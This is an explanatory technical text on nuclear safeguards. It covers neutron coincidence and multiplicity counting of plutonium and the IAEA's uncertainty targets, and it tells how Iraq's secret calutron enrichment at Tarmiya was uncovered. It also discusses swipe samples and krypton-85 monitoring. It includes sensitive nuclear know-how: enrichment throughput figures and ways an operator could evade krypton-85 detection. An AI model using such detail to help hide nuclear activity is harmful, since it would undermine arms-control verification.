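One way is to take a small sample and send it for mass spectrometry, which sorts atoms by weight. The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) treats the uncertainty from this step as negligible. But sampling loses part of the advantage of measuring a closed container, and the result has to wait for laboratory work.

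The alternative is to measure gamma rays through the container wall. Each isotope emits them at characteristic energies, and a germanium detector can separate the lines in the spectrum. The relative strengths of the lines give the isotope ratios, even if the total mass is unknown. Plutonium-242 has no usable line, so analysts take its share from other information or estimate it from the shares of the other isotopes.

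The accuracy of gamma-ray measurements depends heavily on the equipment and the shielding around the sample. For low-burnup oxide behind thin shielding, the IAEA's figures imply an uncertainty in the effective plutonium-240 share of about 1.7 per cent with the best-suited detectors and about 16 per cent with portable, electrically cooled ones. The calculation divides by this share, so the error passes directly into the total. If the neutron measurement is good to 1.1 per cent, the uncertainty in total plutonium is about 2 per cent with the best-suited detectors. With the portable ones it is still about 16 per cent, and a better neutron counter would reduce it very little.

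### Accuracy in working plants

The IAEA's target values are uncertainties that inspectors and plant laboratories should be able to achieve in normal working conditions. IAEA analysts derive initial estimates from a database of more than 30 years of inspectors' measurements, each paired with the operator's declared value, and outside experts then review the estimates. The figures below are for passive coincidence counting, at one standard deviation. Mixed oxide is a blend of uranium and plutonium oxides used as reactor fuel.

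| Material | Random | Systematic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can of plutonium oxide | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Mixed oxide, over 10% plutonium | 2.0% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Mixed oxide, under 10% plutonium | 4.0% | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| Clean mixed-oxide scrap | 5.0% | 2.0% | 5.4% |
| Drum of waste containing plutonium oxide | 10.0% | 5.0% | 11.2% |

The inspector counts neutrons from the can of oxide for 300 seconds. The current version of the counter detects about 17 per cent of them.

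The difference between random and systematic error matters when inspectors add up a whole store, such as 800 kg of plutonium in 400 cans. A random error of 1 per cent is 20 g per can, but these errors partly cancel, so the error in the total is only about 400 g. A systematic error of 0.5 per cent does not cancel and comes to 4 kg, and repeating the measurements with the same calibration would not reduce it.

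Scrap and waste give worse results because they differ more from the reference samples that inspectors use for calibration. Krick and Menlove report tests of a small californium-252 source, which also fissions spontaneously, in cans with various fillings. Magnesium oxide, sand and ash changed the coincidence count by less than 6 per cent. A polyethylene lining 1.2 cm thick raised the count by 17 per cent, because the plastic slowed more neutrons to speeds at which the tubes could absorb them, but a 4.3 cm lining lowered it by 17 per cent.

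Inspectors can correct for such effects with a source of known strength. They place it beside the item, measure how much the item changes the source's count rate, and adjust the plutonium signal accordingly. In tests on one-gallon scrap cans with another counter, the fillings raised coincidence rates by as much as 36 per cent, and the correction brought all the results to within 5 per cent of the value for an empty can.

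The IAEA also suggests comparing two analyses of the same data. One uses only the coincidence rate and reads the mass from a calibration curve. The other also uses the total neutron rate and the proportion of neutrons from alpha particles, which is calculated assuming the sample is pure. The first can be wrong if the item has an unusual shape or density, and the second if it contains unexpected impurities, so a disagreement between them is a reason to investigate.

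### A faster counter on the Idaho plates

Most of the measuring time in a helium-3 counter is needed to overcome accidental coincidences, which are numerous because the window has to be long enough for neutrons to slow down. Di Fulvio and colleagues built a counter that detects fast neutrons directly, using 16 organic scintillators, materials that flash when a neutron knocks a hydrogen nucleus out of place. Because the neutrons don't have to slow down first, the window could be 40 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), 800 times shorter than the 32 microseconds of the older counter. At a given pulse rate, this cuts accidental coincidences by the same factor.

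Scintillators respond to gamma rays as well as neutrons, and even behind 1.2 cm of lead the detectors registered about 65 gamma rays for each neutron from the reactor-grade plates. The researchers separated the two by pulse shape, since the light from a neutron fades more slowly. A neutron can also bounce from one detector into another and be counted as a pair. To limit this, they discarded coincidences between detectors directly above and below each other, which removed about 9 per cent of the signal.

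For the Idaho tests, Di Fulvio and colleagues stacked between one and 19 plates of about 100 g each, giving effective masses from 4.7 to 476 g. They calibrated the counter on stacks of three, nine and 15 plates and treated the other stacks as unknown. Above 50 g of effective mass, the uncertainty fell below 1 per cent in four minutes. The relative uncertainty was higher for smaller samples. A single low-burnup plate with a true effective mass of 4.70 g was measured at 4.78 g, with an uncertainty of 0.11 g. For comparison, they cite a helium-3 counter that needed 110 minutes to reach 1.3 per cent on a metal sample of 9.39 g.

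The errors were sometimes larger than the stated uncertainties. For 19 reactor-grade plates, the estimate was 470.5 g and the true value was 475.9 g. The error was only 1.1 per cent, but it was 3.6 times the stated uncertainty of 1.5 g, which suggests that the calibration curve did not fit the largest stack as well as the calculation assumed.

These results are also for effective mass. The researchers could compare them with the true values because they already knew the isotopes in every plate. In their main analysis, they calibrated the two kinds of plate separately, because the relation between coincidences and effective mass depends on the composition and on how many further fissions the neutrons cause in the metal.

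## Multiplicity counting: three measurements for three unknowns

Coincidence counting works well for pure plutonium but fails on damp or contaminated oxide, partly oxidised metal and scrap, which inspectors also have to measure. The Los Alamos manual *Application Guide to Neutron Multiplicity Counting* (Ensslin, Harker and colleagues, 1998) explains why. A typical item has at least three unknown properties: its mass, how often its neutrons cause further fissions, and how many single neutrons its alpha particles knock out of light elements. A coincidence counter gives only two measurements, the total neutron rate and the rate of related pairs. Multiplicity counting adds the rate of related triples, so an analyst can solve for all three unknowns.

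### Fissions that cause more fissions

A neutron released inside a piece of plutonium may split another nucleus before escaping. This induced fission usually happens in plutonium-239, and at typical neutron energies it releases 3.16 neutrons on average, compared with 2.16 for a spontaneous fission of plutonium-240. Some of these neutrons cause further fissions. The neutrons from such a chain leave the item within a tiny fraction of the time the counter needs to detect them, so the counter registers them as one larger group.

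The leakage multiplication, M, is the average number of neutrons that escape for each neutron that starts out. If p is the probability that a neutron causes a fission, ν is the average number of neutrons from an induced fission, and the item absorbs no neutrons in other ways, then

M = (1 − p) ÷ (1 − pν)

If slightly more than 2 per cent of neutrons cause a fission, the multiplication, M, is 1.05. Ensslin and colleagues give 1.04 as typical of a few hundred grams of plutonium oxide. That multiplication increases the number of escaping neutrons by 4 per cent, related pairs by about 17 per cent and related triples by about 67 per cent. So an inspector who counts 17 per cent more pairs than expected can't tell whether the can holds more plutonium or the same amount in a denser lump.

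Inspectors can use the total neutron rate to correct for this only if the item is pure, because the correction relies on a calculated proportion of single neutrons.

### The point model

The equations that connect the three count rates to the three unknowns are called the point model because they treat the item as if all its neutrons started at one point. Ensslin and colleagues credit the derivation to Böhnel and to Hage, who worked independently and published in 1985. Cifarelli and Hage published solutions for other sets of three unknowns in 1986.

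| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| S, D, T | Singles, doubles and triples: neutrons, related pairs and related triples counted per second, without background | Measured |
| F | Spontaneous fissions per second in the item | Unknown |
| M | Leakage multiplication | Unknown |
| α | Ratio of single neutrons knocked out by alpha particles to neutrons from spontaneous fission | Unknown |
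| ε | Detector efficiency, the share of escaping neutrons that the counter detects | 0.533 |
| f_d, f_t | Shares of detected pairs and triples that fall within the counter's time window | 0.628, 0.358 |
| ν_s1, ν_s2, ν_s3 | Averages of n, n(n − 1) and n(n − 1)(n − 2), where n is the number of neutrons from a spontaneous fission | 2.156, 3.825, 5.336 |
| ν_i1, ν_i2, ν_i3 | The same averages for an induced fission | 3.163, 8.240, 17.321 |

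The averages are the mean numbers of ordered pairs and triples of neutrons per fission. For example, a fission that releases three neutrons produces six ordered pairs, or three pairs if we ignore order.

It helps to define one more quantity, q, the average number of induced fissions for each starting neutron. Each induced fission uses up one neutron and releases ν_i1, a net gain of ν_i1 − 1, so

q = (M − 1) ÷ (ν_i1 − 1)

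The three equations are then

S = ε F M ν_s1(1 + α)

D = ½ ε² f_d F M² [ν_s2 + q ν_s1(1 + α) ν_i2]

T = ⅙ ε³ f_t F M³ [ν_s3 + q(3ν_s2 ν_i2 + ν_s1(1 + α) ν_i3) + 3q² ν_s1(1 + α) ν_i2²]

The singles rate is the number of neutrons that start out each second, Fν_s1(1 + α), multiplied by M to give the number that escape and by ε to give the number detected.

In the doubles equation, each pair of related neutrons traces back to the fission where their lines of descent separated, either the original spontaneous fission (the ν_s2 term) or an induced fission (the term with q). Each line then leads to M escaping neutrons on average, which gives the factor M², and the counter must detect both neutrons in the pair, which gives the factor ε².

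The triples equation follows the same logic but has more cases. Three lines of descent can separate at a single fission, or two can separate at one fission and one of them can separate again at a later fission.

The equations also assume that the detection efficiency and the probability that a neutron causes a fission are the same throughout the item, that neutrons from alpha-particle reactions have the same energies as those from fission, and that nothing in the item absorbs neutrons without fission. Real items depart from these assumptions to different degrees.

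### Two items that look the same to a coincidence counter

The example uses the settings Ensslin and colleagues list for one multiplicity counter, and their figure of 473 fissions per second per gram of plutonium-240. Item A could be about 400 g of clean reactor-grade oxide, and item B about a kilogram of dense, impure low-burnup oxide.

| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium-240 effective mass | 100 g | 50 g |
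| Multiplication, M | 1.05 | 1.151 |
| Single-neutron ratio, α | 0.60 | 1.92 |
| Singles per second | 91,300 | 91,300 |
| Doubles per second | 20,850 | 20,850 |
| Triples per second | 4,590 | 8,440 |

A coincidence counter would give identical readings for items A and B. An analyst who assumed that both were clean oxide, with α = 0.6, would calculate 100 g for each and overestimate the mass of B by a factor of two. Induced fissions produce about 15 per cent of the doubles in A and 49 per cent in B.

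The triples rate distinguishes them. Eliminating F and α from the three equations leaves a cubic equation for M:

M³ + cM² + bM + a = 0

With Δ = ν_s2 ν_i3 − ν_s3 ν_i2, the coefficients are

a = −6T ν_s2(ν_i1 − 1) ÷ (ε² f_t S Δ)

b = 2D[ν_s3(ν_i1 − 1) − 3ν_s2 ν_i2] ÷ (ε f_d S Δ)

c = 6D ν_s2 ν_i2 ÷ (ε f_d S Δ) − 1

Only a depends on the triples. Items A and B therefore share b = −5.082 and c = 4.789, while a is −1.101 for A and −2.024 for B. Each equation has exactly one positive solution, M = 1.05 for A and M = 1.151 for B. The analyst can then calculate the other two unknowns:

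F = [2D ÷ (ε f_d) − M(M − 1) ν_i2 S ÷ (ν_i1 − 1)] ÷ (ε M² ν_s2)

α = S ÷ (ε F M ν_s1) − 1

The subtraction in the first of these removes the pairs from induced fissions. Dividing F by 473 gives effective masses of 100 g and 50 g. As with coincidence counting, the analyst needs the isotope ratios to convert effective mass to total plutonium.

Ensslin and colleagues call the solution "exact, complete, and self-contained", and point out that it needs no calibration against known samples of the same material. But three equations with three unknowns leave no spare measurement to test the model. If an item violates the model's assumptions, the equations usually still have a solution, but it is wrong.

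### Why triples are noisy

A counter registers a triple only if it detects all three neutrons, and the chance of that is its efficiency cubed. This is about 0.17 per cent for Krick and Menlove's counter, which has an efficiency of 12 per cent, and 15 per cent for the counter in the example. Multiplicity counters therefore surround the item with several rings of helium-3 tubes. *Standard Test Method for Nondestructive Assay of Plutonium* (2008), from the US-based standards organisation ASTM, gives typical efficiencies of 40 to 60 per cent for multiplicity counters and 15 to 25 per cent for ordinary coincidence counters.

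Unrelated neutrons also create more false triples than false pairs. Ensslin and colleagues list the raw counts for a 60 g sample of plutonium oxide, in which the counter registered about 37 million neutrons. The counts work out as follows:

| | Count |
|---|---|
| Apparent triples | 3.17 million |
| Minus those in a delayed window, which are accidental | 1.66 million |
| Minus real pairs joined by an unrelated neutron | 0.98 million |
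| Real triples | 0.53 million |

Only one apparent triple in six was real, compared with nearly one apparent pair in three. As with pairs, subtracting the accidental counts leaves their random variation in the result. In the example above, a 1 per cent error in the triples rate alone would change the calculated mass of A by about 0.7 per cent and of B by about 1.8 per cent.

Impurities make this worse, because they add single neutrons that form accidental triples. For scrap with α = 5, Ensslin and colleagues expect a random error of 2 to 12 per cent after 1,000 seconds with multiplicity counting, compared with about 0.5 per cent for coincidence counting. For some salts with α between 13 and 29, the typical error was 20 per cent. ASTM puts the practical limit at about α = 10. Coincidence counting is still better for material the inspector knows to be pure, because it doesn't use the noisy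 triples.

IAEA inspectors used the method at the Hanford site in Washington State on 69 items of plutonium oxide that the United States had declared surplus to its weapons programme. They counted each item for 20 to 30 minutes. The measured and declared masses differed by 0.02 per cent on average, but only 28 items were within 3 per cent of their declared mass. Sixty-seven were within 18 per cent, the limit for detecting that part of an item was missing. One of the two items outside that limit differed by 22 per cent. It had an α of about 6 and a random error of about 13 per cent, and chemical analysis later agreed with the declaration.

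### Efficiency as a fourth unknown

The solution above works only if the operator knows the detector's efficiency, which is usually found by measuring a californium source of known strength. But the contents of a container can change the efficiency by slowing neutrons down. Neutrons from different light elements also start with different energies, averaging 1.2 million electronvolts from fluorine and 4.2 million from beryllium, compared with about 2 million from spontaneous fission.

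Suppose that packing material around item A lowers the efficiency by a tenth, from 0.533 to 0.480, and the analyst doesn't know this. Singles fall by 10 per cent, doubles by 19 per cent and triples by 27 per cent. With the old efficiency, the equations give an effective mass of 86 g, M = 1.036 and α = 0.69. The same rates fit a 100 g item at the lower efficiency and an 86 g item at the higher one, and all three calculated values are plausible for an oxide, so the analyst couldn't tell from the result that the mass is 14 per cent too low.

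For drums of waste, where the plutonium is usually too dilute to multiply much, analysts can set M to 1 and solve for the efficiency instead. The equations then simplify to

ε = 3 f_d ν_s2 T ÷ (f_t ν_s3 D)

F = 2D ÷ (ε² f_d ν_s2)

Substituting the first into the second shows that the calculated mass is proportional to D³ ÷ T², so a 1 per cent error in the triples causes a 2 per cent error in the mass. Ensslin and colleagues estimate that solving for efficiency makes the random error three to four times larger, and that this error is then 5 to 15 per cent at best. They recommend measuring the efficiency separately, for example with a californium source beside the drum.

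A fourth count rate could in principle supply the missing equation. *Point model equations for neutron correlation counting* extends Böhnel's equations beyond triples to groups of any size. But the chance of detecting four related neutrons depends on the fourth power of the detection efficiency, so counts of groups of four would be even noisier than counts of triples.

Designers instead try to keep the efficiency constant. They place rings of tubes at different depths in the polyethylene, so that the inner rings detect more slow neutrons and the outer rings more fast ones, while the total stays nearly the same. The ratio of inner-ring to outer-ring counts also gives a rough measure of neutron energy, which analysts can use to correct the result or identify a suspicious item.

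### Large pieces of metal

The assumption that every neutron has the same chance of causing a fission works for oxide powder but fails for dense metal. A neutron that starts at the centre of a large piece has to travel through more plutonium than one that starts near the surface, so it is more likely to cause a fission.

This makes the calculated mass too low, as a simple example shows. Suppose that half the spontaneous fissions in a pure metal item occur where M is 1.3 and half where M is 1.5. The average is 1.4, but triples increase so steeply with multiplication that most of them come from the half with the higher M. Applying the point model to the combined rates gives M = 1.43. The analyst then attributes too many of the pairs to induced fission, so the calculated mass is 8 per cent too low.

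Ensslin and colleagues report errors of similar size for real metal. The figures below come from measurements at Livermore in California and show the average error, then the standard deviation among the items. The coincidence analysis assumed that the items were pure.

| | Coincidence counting | Multiplicity counting | Multiplicity, corrected for uneven multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 metal items | −21.7% ± 14.1% | −9.3% ± 4.6% | −0.1% ± 2.7% |
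| 45 oxide items | +10.0% ± 12.2% | −0.1% ± 2.2% | +0.1% ± 2.1% |

The correction multiplies the calculated mass by a factor that depends on the measured multiplication:

correction factor = a + b(M − 1) + c(M − 1)²

Here a, b and c are constants unrelated to the coefficients of the cubic equation. Analysts fit them to measurements of metal items of known mass, or simulate the neutrons' paths if they know the item's approximate size and density. The near-zero average after correction is weak evidence for the method, because the data used to develop the correction included Livermore measurements. The smaller spread among the items is more informative, because it shows that measured multiplication predicts much of the error. Across a larger collection of metal measurements from several sites, the correction reduced the spread from 7.1 to 3.5 per cent.

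ASTM requires such a correction for items that contain at least one metal lump of several hundred grams or more. A correction based only on M can't fully account for shape, because a flat disc and a compact lump can have the same average multiplication but different variation in multiplication from point to point inside.

Researchers have recently tried to replace the point model with one that includes the item's geometry. Lartaud and colleagues found that the point model gave significantly biased predictions for a simple object made of different materials. They tried to replace it with a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty. *Estimating subcritical multiplication from stochastic neutron noise* (2026) used simulations of cubes to compare how far each approach was from a full calculation of the fluctuations in the neutron counts.

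| k | Error of the point model | Error of the spatial model (size only) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +48% | about 0.2% |
| 0.8 | +27% | about 1% |
| 0.5 | −25% | about 10% |

These errors are in the predicted signal, not in the mass, and the cubes with k of 0.8 and 0.9 multiply neutrons far more than a typical can of oxide does. The point model is still the usual reference. *PyNMC* (2026), an open-source simulator of multiplicity counters, uses it to check its results.

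### Spent fuel and the curium problem

Spent fuel violates a more basic assumption, that plutonium is the source of the spontaneous fissions. In a reactor, some of the fuel's plutonium absorbs neutrons and eventually becomes curium-244. According to the Los Alamos manual, a gram of curium-244 emits about 10.8 million neutrons a second from spontaneous fission, compared with 1,020 for a gram of plutonium-240. One gram of curium-244 therefore emits as many neutrons as about 10.6 kg of plutonium-240. ASTM warns that curium makes the plutonium result too high and that multiplicity counting does not correct for it.

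Inspectors can still use the curium neutrons if they know the ratio of plutonium to curium:

plutonium mass = curium mass from neutron counting × (plutonium ÷ curium)

*The use of curium neutrons to verify plutonium in spent fuel*, a report from Los Alamos and the Tokai reprocessing plant in Japan, proposed measuring this ratio after the plant had dissolved the fuel in acid. X-ray measurements would give the amount of plutonium in the solution, and neutron counting would give the amount of curium. Inspectors could then apply the ratio to leftover fuel cladding and waste, where the plutonium is hard to measure directly.

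For an intact fuel assembly, the ratio must come from a model of the fuel's history. It depends on the initial enrichment, how much energy the fuel produced, and how long ago it left the reactor. Curium-244 has a half-life of 18 years, so the neutron signal falls by about half in that time while the plutonium-240 hardly changes. An operator who misreports the history could therefore cause an error in the plutonium estimate even if the neutron count is perfect. Researchers can test the fuel models on small samples. *An absolute measurement of the neutron production rate* compares the measured neutron output of a segment of a spent fuel rod with the predictions of three computer codes.

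Operators usually store spent fuel in pools, where water slows the neutrons and lets them cause fissions later than the point model allows. *Generalized multiplication correlation model* (1999) concluded that Böhnel's equations do not hold under these conditions and proposed new ones that include both fast and slow neutrons.

The delay can also be useful. For *Results of the Swedish Spent Fuel Measurement Field Trials*, Trahan, McMath and colleagues measured 50 spent fuel assemblies underwater at the Clab storage facility. Neutrons from curium slowed down in the water between the fuel rods and caused fissions in the remaining uranium and plutonium. The researchers estimated multiplication from the times between detected neutrons, then combined it with the total neutron rate to estimate how much plutonium the assemblies contained.

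For the 25 assemblies from pressurised water reactors, the typical error in plutonium mass was about 2 per cent. The researchers had fitted their curve to these same assemblies, so this error doesn't show how well the method would work on an unfamiliar one. The curve was very flat. In the most common design, the plutonium mass, adjusted for multiplication, increased only as the 0.143 power of the adjusted neutron rate, so doubling that rate increased the estimate by about 10 per cent. Small counting errors therefore matter little, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that the assembly resembles those used to fit the curve.

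In earlier simulations, the team had needed to know each assembly's cooling time, but the Swedish measurements fitted a curve without it. Trahan and colleagues attribute this to the fuel's history, because power companies had used nearly all of it in economically sensible ways, whereas the simulations included many unrealistic combinations. An assembly irradiated briefly to make weapons plutonium would not fit this pattern, yet it is the kind an inspector would most want to identify.

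### Warheads behind an information barrier

Multiplicity counting could also help inspectors confirm that an object presented for dismantlement contains the plutonium expected of a nuclear warhead. The owner would not let them see the raw data, because the exact mass and multiplication could reveal secrets about the design. The measurements would instead go through an information barrier, a system that processes them internally and shows only an agreed result, such as a green light if the plutonium mass is above a threshold and a red light if it isn't. A green light gives the inspector a lower bound on the mass but not an estimate of it.

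The equipment has to estimate its own uncertainty to apply the threshold. McArthur (2014), in *Measured and Theoretical Errors for Multiplicity Counting*, studied this as part of a University of Hamburg project on verifying warheads. Singles, doubles and triples come from the same stream of neutrons, so their errors are correlated, and treating them as independent can give the wrong uncertainty for the mass. McArthur repeated the measurement, calculated how the three rates vary together, and carried those correlations through the equations.

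Researchers tested neutron counting for disarmament at the Belgian Nuclear Research Centre in 2019, using well-characterised mixed-oxide fuel behind various types of shielding. *Neutron coincidence counters for disarmament verification* (2023) reports that masses calculated with point-model equations were 15 per cent too low on average. Masses calculated with a detailed simulation of the equipment and the room were typically a few per cent too high, with some outliers.

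If a barrier had the same 15 per cent bias, an object would need about 1.18 times the threshold mass to pass. A 10 per cent margin for random error would raise this to about 1.3 times. Underestimating the mass makes false green lights less likely, but a genuine warhead could fail if the parties set the threshold too close to its true mass. The point model also needs a correction for plutonium metal, which warheads contain, and the inspector would not know the shape and density needed to calculate it.

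A green light based on neutrons alone would not prove that the object contained plutonium, because about 12 mg of curium-244 undergoes as many spontaneous fissions as 100 g of plutonium-240. ASTM notes that the ratio of triples to doubles can sometimes reveal such a source, but the inspector would not see that ratio. The equipment behind the barrier would have to check the ratio and also measure gamma rays to confirm that plutonium was present and determine its isotopes.

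## Looking for undeclared nuclear facilities after Iraq, from 1991

An inspector can use a neutron counter only on a container that the operator presents, and before 1991 nearly all IAEA inspections were similarly limited to material that the state had declared. Iraq went through these inspections for years while it built an undeclared enrichment programme, part of it on a site that inspectors visited regularly. The programme's main plant had a 175 MW electricity supply, yet neither the agency nor foreign intelligence services recognised its purpose until after the Gulf War.

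### Enriching uranium with magnets

Iraq began to explore electromagnetic isotope separation in 1982, the year after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor, according to Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*. Both men had taken part in the inspections. The machines, called calutrons, send a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms (ions) through a magnetic field, which bends lighter ions into a slightly tighter curve. If the ions have the same charge and energy, the radius of the curve depends on the square root of their mass:

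r₂₃₈ ÷ r₂₃₅ = √(238 ÷ 235) ≈ 1.0064

The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* calls the machines at the main plant 1,200 mm units. With a curve of that radius, the two beams are about 15 mm apart after half a turn, far enough for separate collectors to catch them. But each Iraqi ion source was designed for a current of 150 milliamps, which carries only about 32 g of uranium a day, including 0.23 g of uranium-235. A plant therefore needs many ion sources, huge magnets and a lot of electricity.

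Calutrons suited Iraq because the country had large hydroelectric stations that stood idle much of the time. They also used ordinary laboratory and industrial equipment that exporting countries did not control. Iraqi buyers ordered the magnet iron from European foundries as rough castings that looked harmless, and Iraqi factories did the final machining. Iraq had considered gaseous diffusion but rejected it, partly because the purchases might have attracted attention.

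The main plant was at Tarmiya, on the Tigris 45 km north of Baghdad. Its largest process building measured about 80 by 120 metres and had room for 70 calutrons. Two buildings beside it held 132 transformers of 1 MW each, fed by the 175 MW substation on the site. The cables ran underground, as did the line from a larger substation several kilometres away, so there were no pylons like those that had led Charles Reeves to the Soviet plants in the Urals. The site also lacked the air defences and multiple fences that usually mark an important military plant, because the surrounding area was a military exclusion zone.

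As with the Soviet plants, the power supply alone did not reveal the output. The table compares Tarmiya's design output with what diffusion and centrifuges could each produce in a year with 175 MW, using the energy figures given earlier.

| Process | Weapons uranium per year from 175 MW |
|---|---|
| Calutrons, as designed for Tarmiya | 15–30 kg |
| Gaseous diffusion, 2,500 kWh per SWU | 2,900 kg |
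| Gas centrifuges, 100 kWh per SWU | 73,000 kg |

Tarmiya produced far less than it was designed to. Only eight calutrons were running when the war began, and Davis and Kay report that the site had produced about 600 g of uranium enriched to an average of 4 per cent.

### How inspectors recognised Tarmiya

Until 1991, the IAEA inspected Iraq's declared facilities at the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. These facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site (Thorne, 1992, *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*). Iraq developed its first calutrons elsewhere at Tuwaitha. In recollections published by PNNL, a US national laboratory, an inspector said that high earth banks, built to protect against air attack, hid what was happening behind them from inspectors. The agency had the right to demand a special inspection of an undeclared location but had never used it, and its directors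 had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies.

Intelligence analysts and independent experts had also overlooked the method. Specialists regarded calutrons as obsolete because the United States had used them in the Manhattan Project and then abandoned them for gaseous diffusion. During the Gulf War, analysts thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge or missile plant. They realised how important the site was only when a US plane, diverted from another mission, hit the largest building with a few rockets and hundreds of people rushed to remove equipment.

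The first inspection team after the war visited Tarmiya in May 1991 and became suspicious partly because of the site's electricity supply. Iraq had declared that the site made transformers, but Thorne writes that the huge electrical load and the rows of identical distribution cabinets did not fit that explanation. The inspectors could also tell from the layout that the plant was not for centrifuges or missiles, though they still had no proof of what it was.

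The answer came from other evidence. An Iraqi defector said he had worked as an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic separation project. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha just after the inspectors left, and veterans of the Manhattan Project's calutron programme studied the team's photographs of Tarmiya. On 28 June, inspectors arrived without warning at a military camp near Fallujah. The guards refused to let them in, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving from the back. Others followed it by car and photographed nearly a hundred trucks loaded with equipment, including the discs, which were magnet parts. On 7 July, Iraq declared three enrichment methods. It also revealed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported.

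### The Additional Protocol and swipe samples

The most obvious change was in legal access. PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* traces the IAEA's new powers to events in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea in the 1990s. In 1997 the agency adopted the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its existing safeguards agreement. The state must then report much more, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and the use of every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit such places, generally with 24 hours' notice, to check the reports or resolve a question. Under these rules, they could have visited the rest of Tuwaitha.

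But the protocol is voluntary, and inspectors still need a reason to go to a particular place. Kelley (2023) writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the agency has almost never used its older right to special inspections, with minor exceptions in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. Kelley, who twice directed the agency's nuclear inspections in Iraq, attributes this to the diplomatic crisis that such a demand can cause. An analysis by the Washington Institute argues that even the protocol's technical measures have limited power to detect secret activities in a country as large as Iran, which could hide them in the desert or underground.

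Inspectors inside a building can take environmental swipe samples by wiping surfaces with clean cloths. Enrichment plants leak tiny amounts of uranium hexafluoride, which reacts with moisture in the air and leaves particles that are very hard to clean up. A particle of uranium oxide one thousandth of a millimetre across contains more than 10 billion uranium atoms. A mass spectrometer can measure the particle's share of uranium-235, which can show whether a plant that declared low-enriched uranium has made something closer to weapons grade. The analysis takes days or weeks, according to Georgia Tech's *This travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities*.

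Unlike a neutron counter, a swipe can identify isotopes very precisely but gives almost no information about quantity, because a few particles could come from a gram of material or a tonne. The particles may also have come from somewhere else. Kelley reports that several samples from Iraq led to false accusations because they had picked up contamination at the IAEA, which then introduced much stricter handling. In South Africa, inspectors unexpectedly found highly enriched uranium at a site for testing explosives and traced it to a workshop that had handled both natural and highly enriched uranium.

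### Krypton-85 from reprocessing

An observer looking for an undeclared site needs a signal that can be detected from far away. The best known is krypton-85, a radioactive gas that fission produces. It stays trapped in spent reactor fuel and escapes when a reprocessing plant cuts up and dissolves the fuel to extract plutonium. Krypton hardly reacts with anything, so ordinary filters do not stop it and rain does not wash it out of the air.

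During the Cold War, US analysts used krypton-85 to estimate Soviet plutonium production. They measured the gas in the atmosphere, subtracted the releases they attributed to known plants elsewhere, and assigned the remainder to the Soviet Union. As with the regional electricity figures for the Urals, any error in the amount subtracted causes an equal error in the remainder. The conversion from gas to plutonium also depends on the fuel. Fuel from power reactors releases about 28 terabecquerels (TBq, trillions of radioactive decays per second) of krypton-85 per kilogram of plutonium, while fuel irradiated briefly to make weapons-grade plutonium releases about half as much. A release of 112 TBq could therefore come from 4 kg of plutonium or from 8 kg.

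Weekly air samples taken around the Karlsruhe reprocessing plant in Germany between 1985 and 1988 show how the chance of detecting a release falls with distance. The percentages are the chance that one weekly sample reveals a release of about 112 TBq, which corresponds to separating a significant quantity of weapons-grade plutonium in a week.

| Distance from the plant | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
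| Under 1 km | 80–90% |
| 5 km | 70% |
| 39 km | 40% |
| 130 km | 15% |

The gas spreads out as it travels, and the wind may carry it past the station for only a few hours a week. Four weeks of releases at this rate would raise the chance of detection at 130 km to 48 per cent, if each week is independent. But a small plant that took a year to separate the same 8 kg would release only about 2 TBq a week. False alarms are also a problem for a large network. The false alarm rate was below 3.5 per cent at distances up to 40 km, but a rate of 3.5 per cent at 50 stations would still mean about 90 a year.

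Commercial reprocessing makes small plants much harder to find. Krypton-85 has a half-life of 10.7 years, so the gas from decades of reprocessing has built up in the atmosphere. *Characterizing the Global Krypton Background* (Schöppner, Walker and Glaser, 2015) puts the background at about 1.5 becquerels per cubic metre in the Northern Hemisphere and 1.3 in the Southern. At those levels, a release of 112 TBq would add only about one part in 50,000 to the world total, so an analyst has to catch the plume before it disperses. Operating commercial plants also produce plumes. One that separates 10 tonnes of plutonium a year from power-reactor fuel releases around 5,400 TBq a week, nearly 50 times as much as the hidden plant in the example.

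Analysts can use weather models and emission records to calculate how much gas known plants should add at each station, but errors in that calculation can hide a small source. *Present and future potential of krypton-85* modelled the gas from declared plants worldwide and concluded that today's background severely limits the detection of small and medium-sized plutonium production. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of arms-control experts, is more hopeful about larger operations. The summary of its report, IPFM (2018), estimates that about 50 random air samples across 10 million square kilometres, roughly the area of China or the United States, could reveal significant secret reprocessing in the time it takes to separate enough plutonium for a bomb. It also says that ending civilian reprocessing would make detection far easier.

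The method works much better when the location is known. IPFM's *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing* examined the plants at Dimona in Israel and Yongbyon in North Korea, and found that two or three stations downwind of either one would be enough to verify that the plant had stopped reprocessing. An operator could try to evade detection by trapping the krypton or by storing the fuel before reprocessing it, since about 11 years of storage would halve the release.

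### Antineutrinos from reactors

No operator can block antineutrinos, nearly massless particles that pass through almost any amount of matter. The fragments of each fission emit about six of them, so the emission rate follows the reactor's power. Most detectors use a liquid scintillator rich in hydrogen. Very occasionally, an antineutrino strikes a hydrogen nucleus and turns it into a neutron and a positron. The positron produces an immediate flash, and a second flash follows some microseconds later, when another nucleus absorbs the neutron. As in coincidence counting, the short interval distinguishes the signal from most of the background.

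Antineutrinos spread out in all directions, so the rate falls with the square of the distance. Standard values for the emission and the chance of a reaction give a convenient approximation:

interactions per day ≈ P × m ÷ L²

where P is the reactor's heat output in gigawatts, m is the mass of scintillator in tonnes, and L is the distance in kilometres. A real detector registers only some of these interactions.

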